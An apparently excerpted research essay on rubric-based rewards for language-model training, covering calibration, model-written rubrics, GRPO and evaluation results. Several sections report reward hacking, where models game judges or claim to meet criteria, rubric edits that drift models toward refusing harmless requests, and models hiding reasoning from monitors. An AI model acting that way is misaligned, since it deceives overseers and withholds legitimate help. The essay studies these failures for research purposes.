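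One way to reward calibration is the Brier score, a standard measure for probability forecasts. The model states a confidence $q$, and its penalty is $(1-q)^2$ if the answer is right and $q^2$ if it is wrong. If the true probability of being right is $p$, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The first term is zero only when $q = p$, so the model does best by stating its real confidence. A threshold is less demanding because it tests only whether the model's confidence falls on the correct side of $t$.

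But calibration alone is not enough. Suppose one model answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly and states 60% confidence every time. A second model also answers 60 correctly, but states 90% confidence on 50 questions, getting 45 right, and 30% on the other 50, getting 15 right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second helps a user decide which answers to trust. The average Brier penalty is 0.24 for the first model and 0.15 for the second. With a confidence threshold of 0.75 and a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, the first model abstains on every question and scores 0. The second answers only the 50 questions where its confidence is 90% and scores 45 − (5 × 3) = 30.

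Percentages are also awkward in conversation. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model giving a birthday with a stated certainty of 1/365. They prefer what they call behavioural calibration, in which the model gives the most useful answer for which its confidence is at least $t$. It might give a day at a low threshold, "in autumn" at a higher one, and "I don't know" at a higher one still. An evaluator can check this by asking the same questions at several thresholds and comparing accuracy and error rates.

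But a rubric author can't use calibration to choose the threshold for answering. The two advisers who disagreed about the tenant's deposit may both be well calibrated and 80% sure of the rule. One answers because 80% is enough for her, while the other wants 90%, so he first asks where the flat is.

Measuring calibration also requires claims that turn out to be right or wrong. An evaluator can count how often a model gets people's birthdays right, but can't do the same for its advice on which flat to rent or whether to publish an admiring article about a band. For the ambiguous and subjective questions in Moonshot's warning, calibration can cover the factual parts of an answer, such as how noisy the high street is at night. Someone still has to decide whether the answer should recommend one flat or leave the choice open.

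## Rubrics written by models

Writing a rubric for each question takes far more work than applying one general rubric, like K2's, to every question. HealthBench needed 262 physicians for 5,000 conversations, and a developer may want to train on many more questions. Developers therefore often ask a language model to write the criteria.

### What the model starts from

A model can write a rubric from the question alone. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) includes a prompt for this from a method called OpenRubric. The model has to break the user's instruction into testable parts, including implied requirements, and sort them into hard constraints, the core task, style and pitfalls. Where the instruction doesn't settle what a good answer requires, the model can rely only on its own standards.

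Gunjal and colleagues gave their models a reference answer as well. This makes the criteria more concrete, but a criterion may then require a detail from the reference that a good answer could leave out. Other developers start from a document, such as the clinical guidelines used for GAPS. A model can also compare a stronger response with a weaker one and write criteria that distinguish them.

### How a teacher's habits become critical criteria

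Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *QUBRIC*, a training method from Amazon, use such comparisons. The stronger response comes from a teacher model and the weaker one from the model in training. A rubric-writing model reads both, and its prompt contains four main instructions:

- turn explicit constraints in the question into critical criteria
- turn whatever the better response does well and the worse one lacks into critical criteria
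- treat content that appears in both responses as "likely essential", and make it critical too
- find flaws in the worse response and write criteria for the correct behaviour

A critical criterion has a weight of 3 and an optional one a weight of 1. The second and third instructions together make nearly every point in the teacher's answer critical, either because the other model missed it or because both models made it.

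Suppose someone asks how to descale a kettle. The teacher recommends citric acid, explains the chemistry and warns the user to unplug the kettle first. A rubric that follows the prompt could make all three points critical, and an answer that only recommended vinegar, which also works, would fail all three. The prompt requires each criterion to be concrete and test only one thing, and the judge model accepts different wording for the same idea, but neither safeguard checks whether a good answer needs each point.

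Some of QUBRIC's published examples have this problem. One user asked for a profile-editing form built with Angular, a web-programming toolkit. The rubric required a method called `getErrorMessage()` and a fixed list of fields, as if only one good form existed. After a model rewrote the question more narrowly, all four sample answers failed three criteria because they used a valid alternative.

Carelessly rewriting a request can introduce a new norm. In one case, a model narrowed a request for a presentation about automated software testing to a question about the exact definition in one edition of a glossary. The rubric then required the answer to admit having no access to the glossary, although nobody had decided that the request called for caution. All four sample answers failed because they offered help.

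To remedy this, QUBRIC builds a detailed scenario around one or two points from the teachers' answers. In a sample of rubrics, this raised the share of criteria about chains of reasoning from 5.9% to 24.6% and lowered the share about specific facts from 66.6% to 37.7%. The method also gives the teachers more influence, because the rewriting prompt requires the chosen points to be the only valid core answer. For example, QUBRIC turned the Angular question into one about a secure healthcare application. The new question's rubric covers encryption but also requires "signals", an Angular feature, which looks more like a teacher's preference than a security requirement.

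Like the authoring rules for experts, QUBRIC calls for self-contained criteria. Judge models agreed more often on these (average kappa 0.72) than on criteria that left them to decide what was accurate (0.61), although the test had only 59 criteria of the second kind. However, self-contained criteria give a judge less room to correct the rubric author's mistakes.

Comparing the two responses seems to help training. On the difficult prompts in Arena-Hard, a benchmark that uses a judge model, QUBRIC raised the trained model's score from 71.0 to 76.5. When the rubric writer was given only the teacher's response, the score reached 71.1. The comparison probably focuses the criteria on things the model does badly. But a judge model may favor responses that resemble the teachers', so we can't tell from this result how much of the gain is better reasoning and how much is closer imitation.

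### Human and model rubrics with the same judges

RubricBench tests whether model-written criteria lead judges to the answers that people prefer. Its 1,147 pairs of answers come from existing datasets and cover chat, coding, science and mathematics, instruction following and safety. Nine annotators wrote rubrics of 2 to 10 yes-or-no criteria without seeing the answers. Each judge model then picked the better answer in each pair, a choice that guessing would get right half the time. It did this without a rubric, with a rubric it had written itself and with the human rubric.

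| Judge model | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric | Gap between rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% | 27.1 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% | 28.3 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% | 22.1 points |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% | 24.9 points |

The gap was 22 to 28 points for all seven models in this comparison, and generating more rubrics didn't close it. Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57% however many rubrics it sampled, but reached 75.4% with two randomly chosen human criteria and 85.3% with eight.

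The researchers also compared the models' criteria with the human ones. Five generation methods recovered between 26.3% and 53.8% of the human criteria. Between 54.1% and 76.2% of the criteria the models wrote matched no human criterion. CheckEval, the method that recovered the largest share of the human criteria, starts from general criteria that people selected.

### The missing interest rate

In one RubricBench example, a user writes "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" and gives no interest rate. The human-written rubric requires the answer to point out what is missing, ask for it, and avoid calculating from guessed figures. The model-written rubric checks whether the arithmetic is valid under the answer's own assumptions. It therefore favours an answer that assumes 3% over one that asks for the rate.

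With annual compounding at 3%, a single deposit of 120,000 grows to

$$120{,}000 \times 1.03^{30} \approx 291{,}000.$$

At 5% it grows to about 519,000. If the user meant to save 120,000 every year, the total at 3% would be about 5.7 million, so an answer that gives only the first figure could be badly misleading. The table adds a third, invented response and scores all three with equal weights.

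| Response | Human rubric | Model's arithmetic criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the rate and calculates nothing | 3 of 3 | not met |
| Assumes 3% and gives 291,000 | 0 of 3 | met |
| Gives 291,000 at 3% and 519,000 at 5%, says that the rate is missing and asks for it | 2 of 3 | met |

The first response scores higher than the third under the human rubric, but a financial adviser might well prefer the third because it shows the user why the rate matters. The human criterion against guessed figures is strictly cautious, and the two advisers in the example about the tenant's deposit would probably disagree about it. Model-written moral rubrics require slightly more humility than the philosophers' do, so this example doesn't show that models' rubrics are generally overconfident.

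The model's rubric fails more clearly on a request for a program that converts every database query from one language to another. The human rubric requires the answer to admit that covering all cases is unrealistic. The model's rubric counts an answer that admits this as incomplete, and it requires a software library that the user never mentioned.

### How far the RubricBench result goes

The researchers selected pairs that would mislead superficial judges. In many of them, the worse answer is at least 1.5 times as long, better formatted or more confident. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 38.8%, well below chance, which suggests the selection worked. On ordinary pairs, where the better answer often looks better too, the gap could be much smaller.

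The generation prompt may also explain part of the gap. OpenRubric prompts the model for a checklist of whether an answer "strictly and accurately follows all directives" in the instruction. A model that takes this literally won't write criteria that reward a refusal. On the safety questions, where the right answer is often to refuse, Gemini 3 Flash scored 25.3% with criteria it wrote using OpenRubric's prompt and 91.3% with human-written ones. Safety questions make up only 7% of the benchmark, though, so they can't account for the whole gap.

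The figures for unmatched criteria are weaker evidence. The paper calls a criterion "hallucinated" if it is absent from the human rubric, even though it may be sensible. Most human rubrics have four to six criteria. If a model wrote 15 criteria and matched all five in a human rubric, its hallucination rate would still be 67%. OpenRubric's rubrics average 15.4 criteria, and their rate is 72.6%. Length can't explain every case, since RocketEval's rubrics average only 4.4 criteria and more than half of those match nothing in the human rubrics.

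The human rubrics had also been through more editing. Two annotators drafted each one independently, and a senior reviewer kept only the criteria they agreed on and removed any that seemed subjective or inessential. One annotator's first draft would probably contain many "hallucinated" criteria too if judged by the same test. Comparing the two drafts would have shown how much of the mismatch is ordinary disagreement between annotators.

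It's also doubtful whether a rubric is the best record of what people value. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that direct comparisons between answers did far better than rubrics on rank correlation (0.908 against 0.150). This casts more doubt on the recall figures, which treat the human rubric as correct, than on the accuracy figures, which use people's preferences between answers.

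The best support for RubricBench's main conclusion is a small test with people. On 100 pairs of answers, human judges chose the preferred answer 92% of the time with human rubrics and 61% with rubrics written by Gemini, so the problem lies partly in the rubrics and not only in how models apply them. However, RubricBench reports no human score without a rubric, so it is unclear whether Gemini's rubrics misled the judges or merely failed to help them.

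In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) tested small judge models with and without rubrics, on pairs of answers chosen so that the worse answer has the more attractive style. Most of the rubrics the judges wrote themselves barely changed their confidence in the right answer. Kawabata and Sugawara then had GPT-5 rate the rubrics and examined 300 pairs for which the judge had written at least one good rubric and one poor one.

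| Judge model | No rubric | Good rubric | Poor rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3-8B | 50.3% | 58.5% | 39.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.0% | 74.7% | 49.3% |

Using a poor rubric was worse than using no rubric. The size of the difference partly reflects how poor rubrics were defined, because GPT-5's ratings took into account how well a rubric separated the preferred answer from the rejected one.

C2 then trains one model to write helpful rubrics and another to ignore misleading ones. A rubric counts as helpful if it moves the judge towards the preferred answer, so whoever supplied the preferences indirectly decides which criteria the first model learns to write. On the RM-Bench benchmark, this training raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 81.3% to 87.8%, but Tulu3-8B's by less than one percentage point.

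### Judges that preferred AI-written sections

Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta (2026) used expert writing to correct model-written rubrics in *Aligning Autoresearch*. They removed an abstract, introduction, related-work section or conclusion from computer-science papers and had models write a replacement of about the same length. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 compared the replacements with the originals and preferred the AI version in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. The AI version won every comparison when the judging used rubrics that GPT-5.6 had helped design.

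Those rubrics were long checklists of the claims, methods and results that a section should mention. Sections that summarised the whole paper scored higher, and human authors lost points for leaving details to other sections. The rubrics again encode the norm of explicitness, which here works against knowing what to leave out, a skill that experts value.

To correct this, Li and colleagues repeatedly revised the prompt that generates the rubrics. They gave the model Kimi K2.6 the current prompt, the difference between the scores of human and AI sections, and the cases where the AI section had scored higher. The model then proposed a new prompt to shift the difference in the humans' favour. In the first experiment, with 52 sections from 13 papers, the average score on held-out papers rose from 3.4 to 5.0 for human sections and fell from 7.6 to 2.7 for AI sections. The revised rubrics reward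 economy, careful selection and attention to the section's purpose.

The procedure assumes that the expert's version is better. Kimi's instructions were to widen the difference for "genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells", but any feature that distinguishes people from models would also widen it. One check suggests that the rubrics do measure quality. Well-written human papers scored 1.39 points higher than GPT-5.6 on average, and poorly written ones only 0.37 points higher. But even the poorly written papers scored higher, so either GPT-5.6's writing is worse than theirs, or the rubrics give people some credit just for sounding human.

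Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-27B on the revised rubrics. After the first round, it scored 11.0 on the rubrics it had trained on, where the human originals score 10. That round also lowered its score from 10.4 to 7.0 on a second set of rubrics, aimed at its remaining weaknesses. Training on both sets brought the second score back to 10.4.

In September 2026 Jason Weston, one of the researchers, announced that the team had "solved the AI slop problem" (slop is fluent but poor AI writing), according to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026). The human evidence for this is thin. It consists of 38 blind comparisons, all judged by people who had worked on the method. They preferred the trained model to the untrained one by 16 to 2 on sections of their own papers and by 19 to 1 on continuations of stories. The tests compared two versions of one model, so they don't show whether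 readers would prefer the experts' originals to either.

The results also varied between kinds of writing. On Wikipedia articles, training raised the score only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9 without this training. In the stories, the average sentence grew from 13 words to 27, compared with 17 in the human originals. Adding a second reward, which a program calculates from features such as sentence length, brought the average down to 20 words without lowering the rubric score. The rubric score evidently gave little weight to sentence length, even though most readers would notice the change.

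### Experts' taste in research proposals

To write a good rubric, a model needs to know which considerations matter most to experts. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests a related ability by showing models two proposals for AI safety research and asking which one experienced researchers preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Claude Fable 5 matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of the 92 pairs, and most other models were close to chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would match those preferences 77% of the time. Because there are only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way.

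The models' prompt included the researchers' rubric, which instructed graders not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. Baig and colleagues found that models often did so anyway. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If its overall 60% comes from the same runs, it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that shared a question. Removing the question from the prompt raised models' accuracy on those pairs by 17 points. Grading proposals by how well they answer the question would suit OpenRubric's prompt, which calls for criteria about following instructions.

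Before discussion, the experts' preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time. The figure rose to 68% for preferences they held with strong confidence after talking to a colleague. The benchmark leaves out pairs whose scores differed by less than two points, so it tests models on the clearest cases, much as RubricBench keeps only the criteria on which people agreed.

In a discussion of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal and that Fable 5 couldn't search the web. The first point is consistent with the schedule, which gave each researcher 90 minutes to read 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them. With more time, the researchers might agree more often or change their minds about which proposals were better.

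Experts value a proposal partly for how likely the research is to work. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had experts compare AI proposals with human papers without knowing which was which. The AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. A rubric that mainly rewards presentation would miss most of that difference.

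## What training on a rubric passes to the model

The usual algorithm for training on rubric scores is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Like Kimi K2's training algorithm, it compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same question. It then makes the above-average answers more likely and the below-average ones less likely, regardless of how high or low the group's scores are overall.

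### Four answers and three criteria

Suppose a tenant asks whether her landlord may keep the deposit, and the model writes four answers that all reach the right conclusion. The rubric and the answers in this example are invented.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Answer D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the right conclusion (5 points) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Writes out the reasoning (3 points) | yes | yes | no | no |
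| States what could change the conclusion (2 points) | yes | no | yes | no |
| **Score** | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| **Difference from the average (0.75)** | +0.25 | +0.05 | −0.05 | −0.25 |
| **Advantage** | +1.39 | +0.28 | −0.28 | −1.39 |

The last row is what the algorithm uses. It comes from the formula

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s},$$

where $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the group's average and $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores, here 0.18.

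The criterion about the conclusion has no effect, because it adds the same amount to every score and therefore to the average. The criterion about written reasoning puts A and B 0.15 above the average and C and D 0.15 below it. The one about what could change the conclusion moves each answer by 0.1. So this group teaches the model to write out more reasoning and, a little less strongly, to add more caveats, even though half the points are for being right. Changing the weight of the conclusion, or deleting that criterion, would leave the advantages exactly the same. (Some versions of the algorithm don't divide by $s$. In those, a heavy criterion that every answer meets weakens the others.)

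A criterion that none of the answers meets has no effect on training. For a given weight, a criterion affects training most when about half the answers meet it, so its influence depends partly on how often the model's answers already meet it.

The algorithm also applies the same advantage to every word of an answer, so if A happened to open with a compliment, training would make the compliment more likely too. Over thousands of questions, such accidents should mostly cancel out, but features that correlate with meeting criteria will not. Length is one example, since a longer answer has room to meet more criteria.

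### When every answer gets the same score

If all the scores in a group are equal, the model learns nothing from that question. With a pass-or-fail reward this happens often. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, give the probability as

$$p^G + (1-p)^G,$$

where $p$ is the chance that one answer passes and $G$ is the number of answers. With eight answers and $p = 0.1$, it is 43%. With $p = 0.5$, it is under 1%.

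Researchers at the investment company Vanguard trained a model to rewrite search queries. With a pass-or-fail reward, the scores differed in only 6.5% of groups. When they combined automatic measures with a four-criterion rubric based on experts' comments on about 100 rewrites, the scores differed in 44%. This is a practical reason to use rubrics, apart from whose standard they contain.

A rubric can also become less useful during training. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), all eight answers received full marks in 41.2% of groups at one stage of training. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a method that revises the criteria as training proceeds. Retraining with the final rubric alone recovered 5.0% of the method's gains in one test and 20.7% in another. Perhaps the most useful criteria change as the model improves, as one would expect from the arithmetic above.

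Other researchers adjust how much each criterion counts. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, note that the points a rubric's author assigns to a criterion express how much it should matter, not how well it distinguishes the current answers. They treat criteria like exam questions, estimate how difficult and how informative each one is, and reward the level of quality that best explains an answer's pattern of passes and failures. Models trained this way met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria on average across four datasets, with one run for each condition. But a rubric author who gave a criterion 8 points because it matters might object that the algorithm uses a different number.

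### The gains in *Rubrics as Rewards*

In their main experiments, Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics that OpenAI's models had written from reference answers. They also tested how much the rubric's author matters. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers, without reinforcement learning | 20.4% |
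| Rating from 1 to 10, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Rating from 1 to 10 against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, no reference answers | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics based on reference answers | 35.9% |

On this measure, whether the rubric writer had reference answers mattered at least as much as who the writer was. Using reference answers raised the score by about 4 points. Physicians' rubrics did no better than model-written ones based on those answers, even though the test itself uses physicians' criteria. The 1.1-point gap between them probably means little, since what seems to be the same set-up as the last row scored 37.2% in another of the paper's comparisons. When models wrote the rubrics without reference answers, the score ranged from 31.1% to 34.2%, depending on the model.

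The judge model, GPT-4o-mini, both supplied the training rewards and graded the tests, so a model that had learned to write answers it scores highly would do well on both. GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, avoids this problem. On that test, training with the best rubric method beat training on ratings given without a rubric by about 7% in relative terms, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

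The researchers also influenced the standard through the prompt they gave the rubric-writing models. It suggests an "Important" criterion for presenting the explanation first when reasoning should precede the answer, but only an "Optional" one when brevity is valued. The researchers gave "Important" criteria a weight of 0.7 and "Optional" ones a weight of 0.3.

For example, one of the paper's sample rubrics grades answers to a doctor who asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, to avoid correcting too fast. The rubric gives 5 points for the starting dose, 5 for applying the formula and 3 for showing the calculation. A specialist who gave only the starting dose and the reason for going slowly would earn 9 of the 22 positive points, losing the rest mainly for leaving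 out the 780-unit figure, which nobody should act on.

### Higher scores and worse answers

A model can gain points by misleading the judge, or by meeting the criteria a rubric lists at the expense of qualities it leaves out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI examine both in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science rubrics. Every 25 steps, three stronger models checked the criteria that the trained model had just started to receive credit for.

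In medicine, the share of new credits that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% to 65% when GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B, a better judge. *Rubrics as Rewards* also used GPT-4o-mini as its judge, so some of its improvement on HealthBench may come from credits that the checkers would reject.

The judges' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a compound criterion, accepted a point on the right topic in place of the specific claim, or credited something that the answer only implied. The last mistake works against the norm of explicitness, because if the judge fills in missing steps, training does less to reward the model for writing them.

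Even with better judging, the three checkers' preference reversed when they didn't have the rubric. They preferred the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the original on 85.8% of medical prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

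The researchers suspect the cause is what the rubrics list. Criteria that reward including something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that require checking the truth or leaving something out carried 8.6%. A rubric writer can fairly easily list ten facts that belong in an answer, but can't list every way the answer could be misleading or bloated. This explanation is plausible, though the evidence for it is correlational.

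*OPD Before RL* describes a cruder trick, in which answers gained points by claiming to be correct or to meet the criteria. The Kimi K2 rubric guards against this by banning answers that explain their own merits. More generally, *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) found that scores for some aspects of quality systematically fall as the total score rises during training.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures gaming by the gap between the training judge's score and a stronger judge's. This method detects gaming that misleads the training judge, but it would miss much of what Mahmoud and colleagues found, because two judges who correctly apply the same incomplete rubric will agree.

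### Changing only how the criteria combine

To find out what a rubric does to a model, researchers need to change only the rubric. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) comes closest to this. The study trained small models on ready-made medical rubrics, then tested the models on HealthBench's criteria for individual conversations and on its consensus criteria. The training criteria are worded identically in every trained row below.

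| Training reward | Individual criteria | Consensus criteria |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Groups of criteria that earn credit only if all are met | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One rating for the whole rubric | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Training on the weighted sum raised the model's score on the individual criteria but halved its score on the consensus criteria, even though physicians wrote both sets. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both consensus criteria for the case, one of which was that the answer shouldn't bury the advice to see a doctor.

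In a weighted sum, an easy criterion adds as many points as a hard one of equal weight, so the points for a reminder to drink water can offset those lost for missing an emergency. The researchers showed this by editing the original model's answers before any training. Naming an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

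Grouping the criteria, or rating them together, recovered between a third and two-fifths of the loss, which is good evidence that the scoring formula itself affects the trained model. Most of the loss remains unexplained, though missing penalties, which Mahmoud and colleagues blame, may account for some of it. When the researchers rewrote the groups and added a failure condition to each, such as delaying urgent care, the conditions contributed only another 2.3 points. Shorter answers hardly helped, so length alone isn't the cause.

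A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, assigned these scores. When judging without a rubric, it also rated the untrained model's medical answers better in 66% of comparisons, and a model from OpenAI did so in 94%. On writing tasks, however, both judges almost always rated the model trained on the weighted sum better.

### Changing weights and wording

Changing the weights had little effect in the table above and in other experiments. *RUBAS* (2026), a paper on the safety of AI agents, compared weights that a judge model chose for each task with one fixed set. Across three models, safety scores differed by 0.1 to 3.0 points and usefulness scores by at most 1 point. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the labels that marked criteria as essential or optional, the HealthBench score went from 37.2% to 38.8%. Removing the pitfall criteria left the score unchanged at 37.2%.

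These experiments don't show that weights never matter, because none of them reversed an author's priorities, as the two weightings of the shop-price answers did at the start. Even in a reweighted sum, points earned on easy criteria can still make up for points lost on hard ones. But ordinary disagreements about whether an item deserves 5 points or 7 may have too small an effect on the trained model to measure.

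There is less evidence on the effect of a rubric's wording. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RubricOpt*, trained models on the same pairs of better and worse answers, varying only the text of a written criterion that was in the prompt during training but not during the test. Accuracy on MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, was 70.8% after training with a criterion about valid reasoning and 68.6% with one about clarity. This was a pilot experiment, and the 2.2-point difference could easily be chance. The researchers also found that adding a rubric to the prompt substantially changed the direction of the training updates, so the text does affect training, though its effect on accuracy is uncertain.

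*Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026) shows that changes to a rubric can look like improvements and pass the usual benchmark checks, yet still shift the behaviour of models trained on the resulting judgements. One model drifted towards minimal answers and another towards refusing harmless requests. Common safeguards reduced the drift but didn't reliably remove it. The judge chose between pairs of answers instead of awarding rubric scores, so the size of the effect may not carry over to rubric rewards. Still, if rewording a criterion doesn't change the judge's accuracy, a developer has only weak grounds for assuming that it won't change the trained model.

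### Tests on tasks unlike those graded

In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) at Los Alamos National Laboratory tested whether a model learns only to answer the kind of question it trained on or picks up habits that help elsewhere. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, used about 100,000 scientific and technical documents to write questions, each with a rubric of 5 to 10 criteria. The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B, which saw only the questions. The judge model that graded its answers also saw the source passage.

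On new questions of the same kind, the rubric score rose from 26.1% to 71.7%. A version trained to imitate answers reached 41.8%. The researchers also ran four tests that had nothing to do with the documents:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 84.5% | 85.4% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 50.1% | 52.9% |
| GPQA Main (graduate-level science) | 25.2% | 33.9% |
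| GPQA Diamond (a harder selection from GPQA) | 24.2% | 32.3% |

The gains in science are large, but the original model scored no better than guessing on GPQA, where each question has four options. It may have learned to reason better about science, or only to work through a question and choose an option in the required form. The gains in mathematics are small.

The study also has only one training run and doesn't compare the rubrics with another reward, so its results don't show how much the rubrics contributed. The same judge scored the model in training and testing, so some of the large rise in the rubric score may come from the model gaming that judge.

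*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* offers somewhat stronger evidence of transfer, with three runs of each method. Training on science rubrics with the ordinary weighted sum raised accuracy on GPQA Diamond from 41.1% to 44.7% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 42.9% to 49.8% for an 8-billion-parameter model. Training the models to imitate sample answers lowered accuracy for both. Training on medical rubrics didn't help on MedQA, a medical exam. The smaller model's accuracy fell from 65.2% to 62.6%, and the larger model's barely changed. This difference may arise because the science criteria often require a derivation, while many of the medical ones only require the answer to mention something, but the experiments weren't designed to test that.

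Transfer to new situations is even less certain for norms such as caution. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained older Claude models directly on cases that resembled a test of misbehaviour. The models did better on the test but not on separate audits. Training them to advise people about ethical dilemmas worked much better, and nearly eliminated the models' own misbehaviour in a test built on fictional dilemmas. Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability Team Priorities Update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change it only in narrow contexts.

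Neither source isolates the effect of rubrics. But if the same holds for rubric rewards, a model that learns from physicians' rubrics to ask for missing facts may still guess when a tenant asks a legal question without naming the country. An evaluator couldn't tell from higher medical scores whether the model also asks for missing facts in law, and would have to test it on legal questions.

### Hidden reasoning and written justifications

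Most of these experiments used models that either don't write a separate reasoning trace or had that feature switched off, so they provide little evidence about how rubrics affect reasoning that users don't see.

Some labs report limiting how graders use the reasoning trace, as DeepSeek did with R1's helpfulness reward. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it said it could not train the hidden reasoning to follow company policy or suit users' preferences if it wanted to monitor that reasoning for signs of manipulation. The concern is that a model trained to write acceptable thoughts may learn to leave out unacceptable ones while still acting on them.

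Graders who don't see the trace can't score how the model reached its answer. Suppose a model answers the tenant's question twice. In one trace it works out which rule applies and then checks the exceptions. In the other it guesses that the landlord must return the deposit, then looks for a rule to cite. If the final answers are the same, they get the same score and the same advantage, and the algorithm makes both traces more likely. A criterion such as "explains which rule applies" can't distinguish the traces, because both answers contain the explanation.

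How much this matters depends on what the written argument is for. In mathematics, the goal is the proof itself. DeepSeekMath-V2 learned to write proofs that experts accept, and the rubric-trained model in the miracle-steps study made fewer unsupported leaps. Both wrote better mathematics, regardless of how they found it. The tenant seeking advice wants to know whether she will get her money back. The explanation helps her if she can check it, or if it reflects what led the model to its conclusion. A rubric can teach a model to write a more convincing explanation without making the conclusion more likely to be right, and a tenant who can't check the law may then trust the conclusion more.
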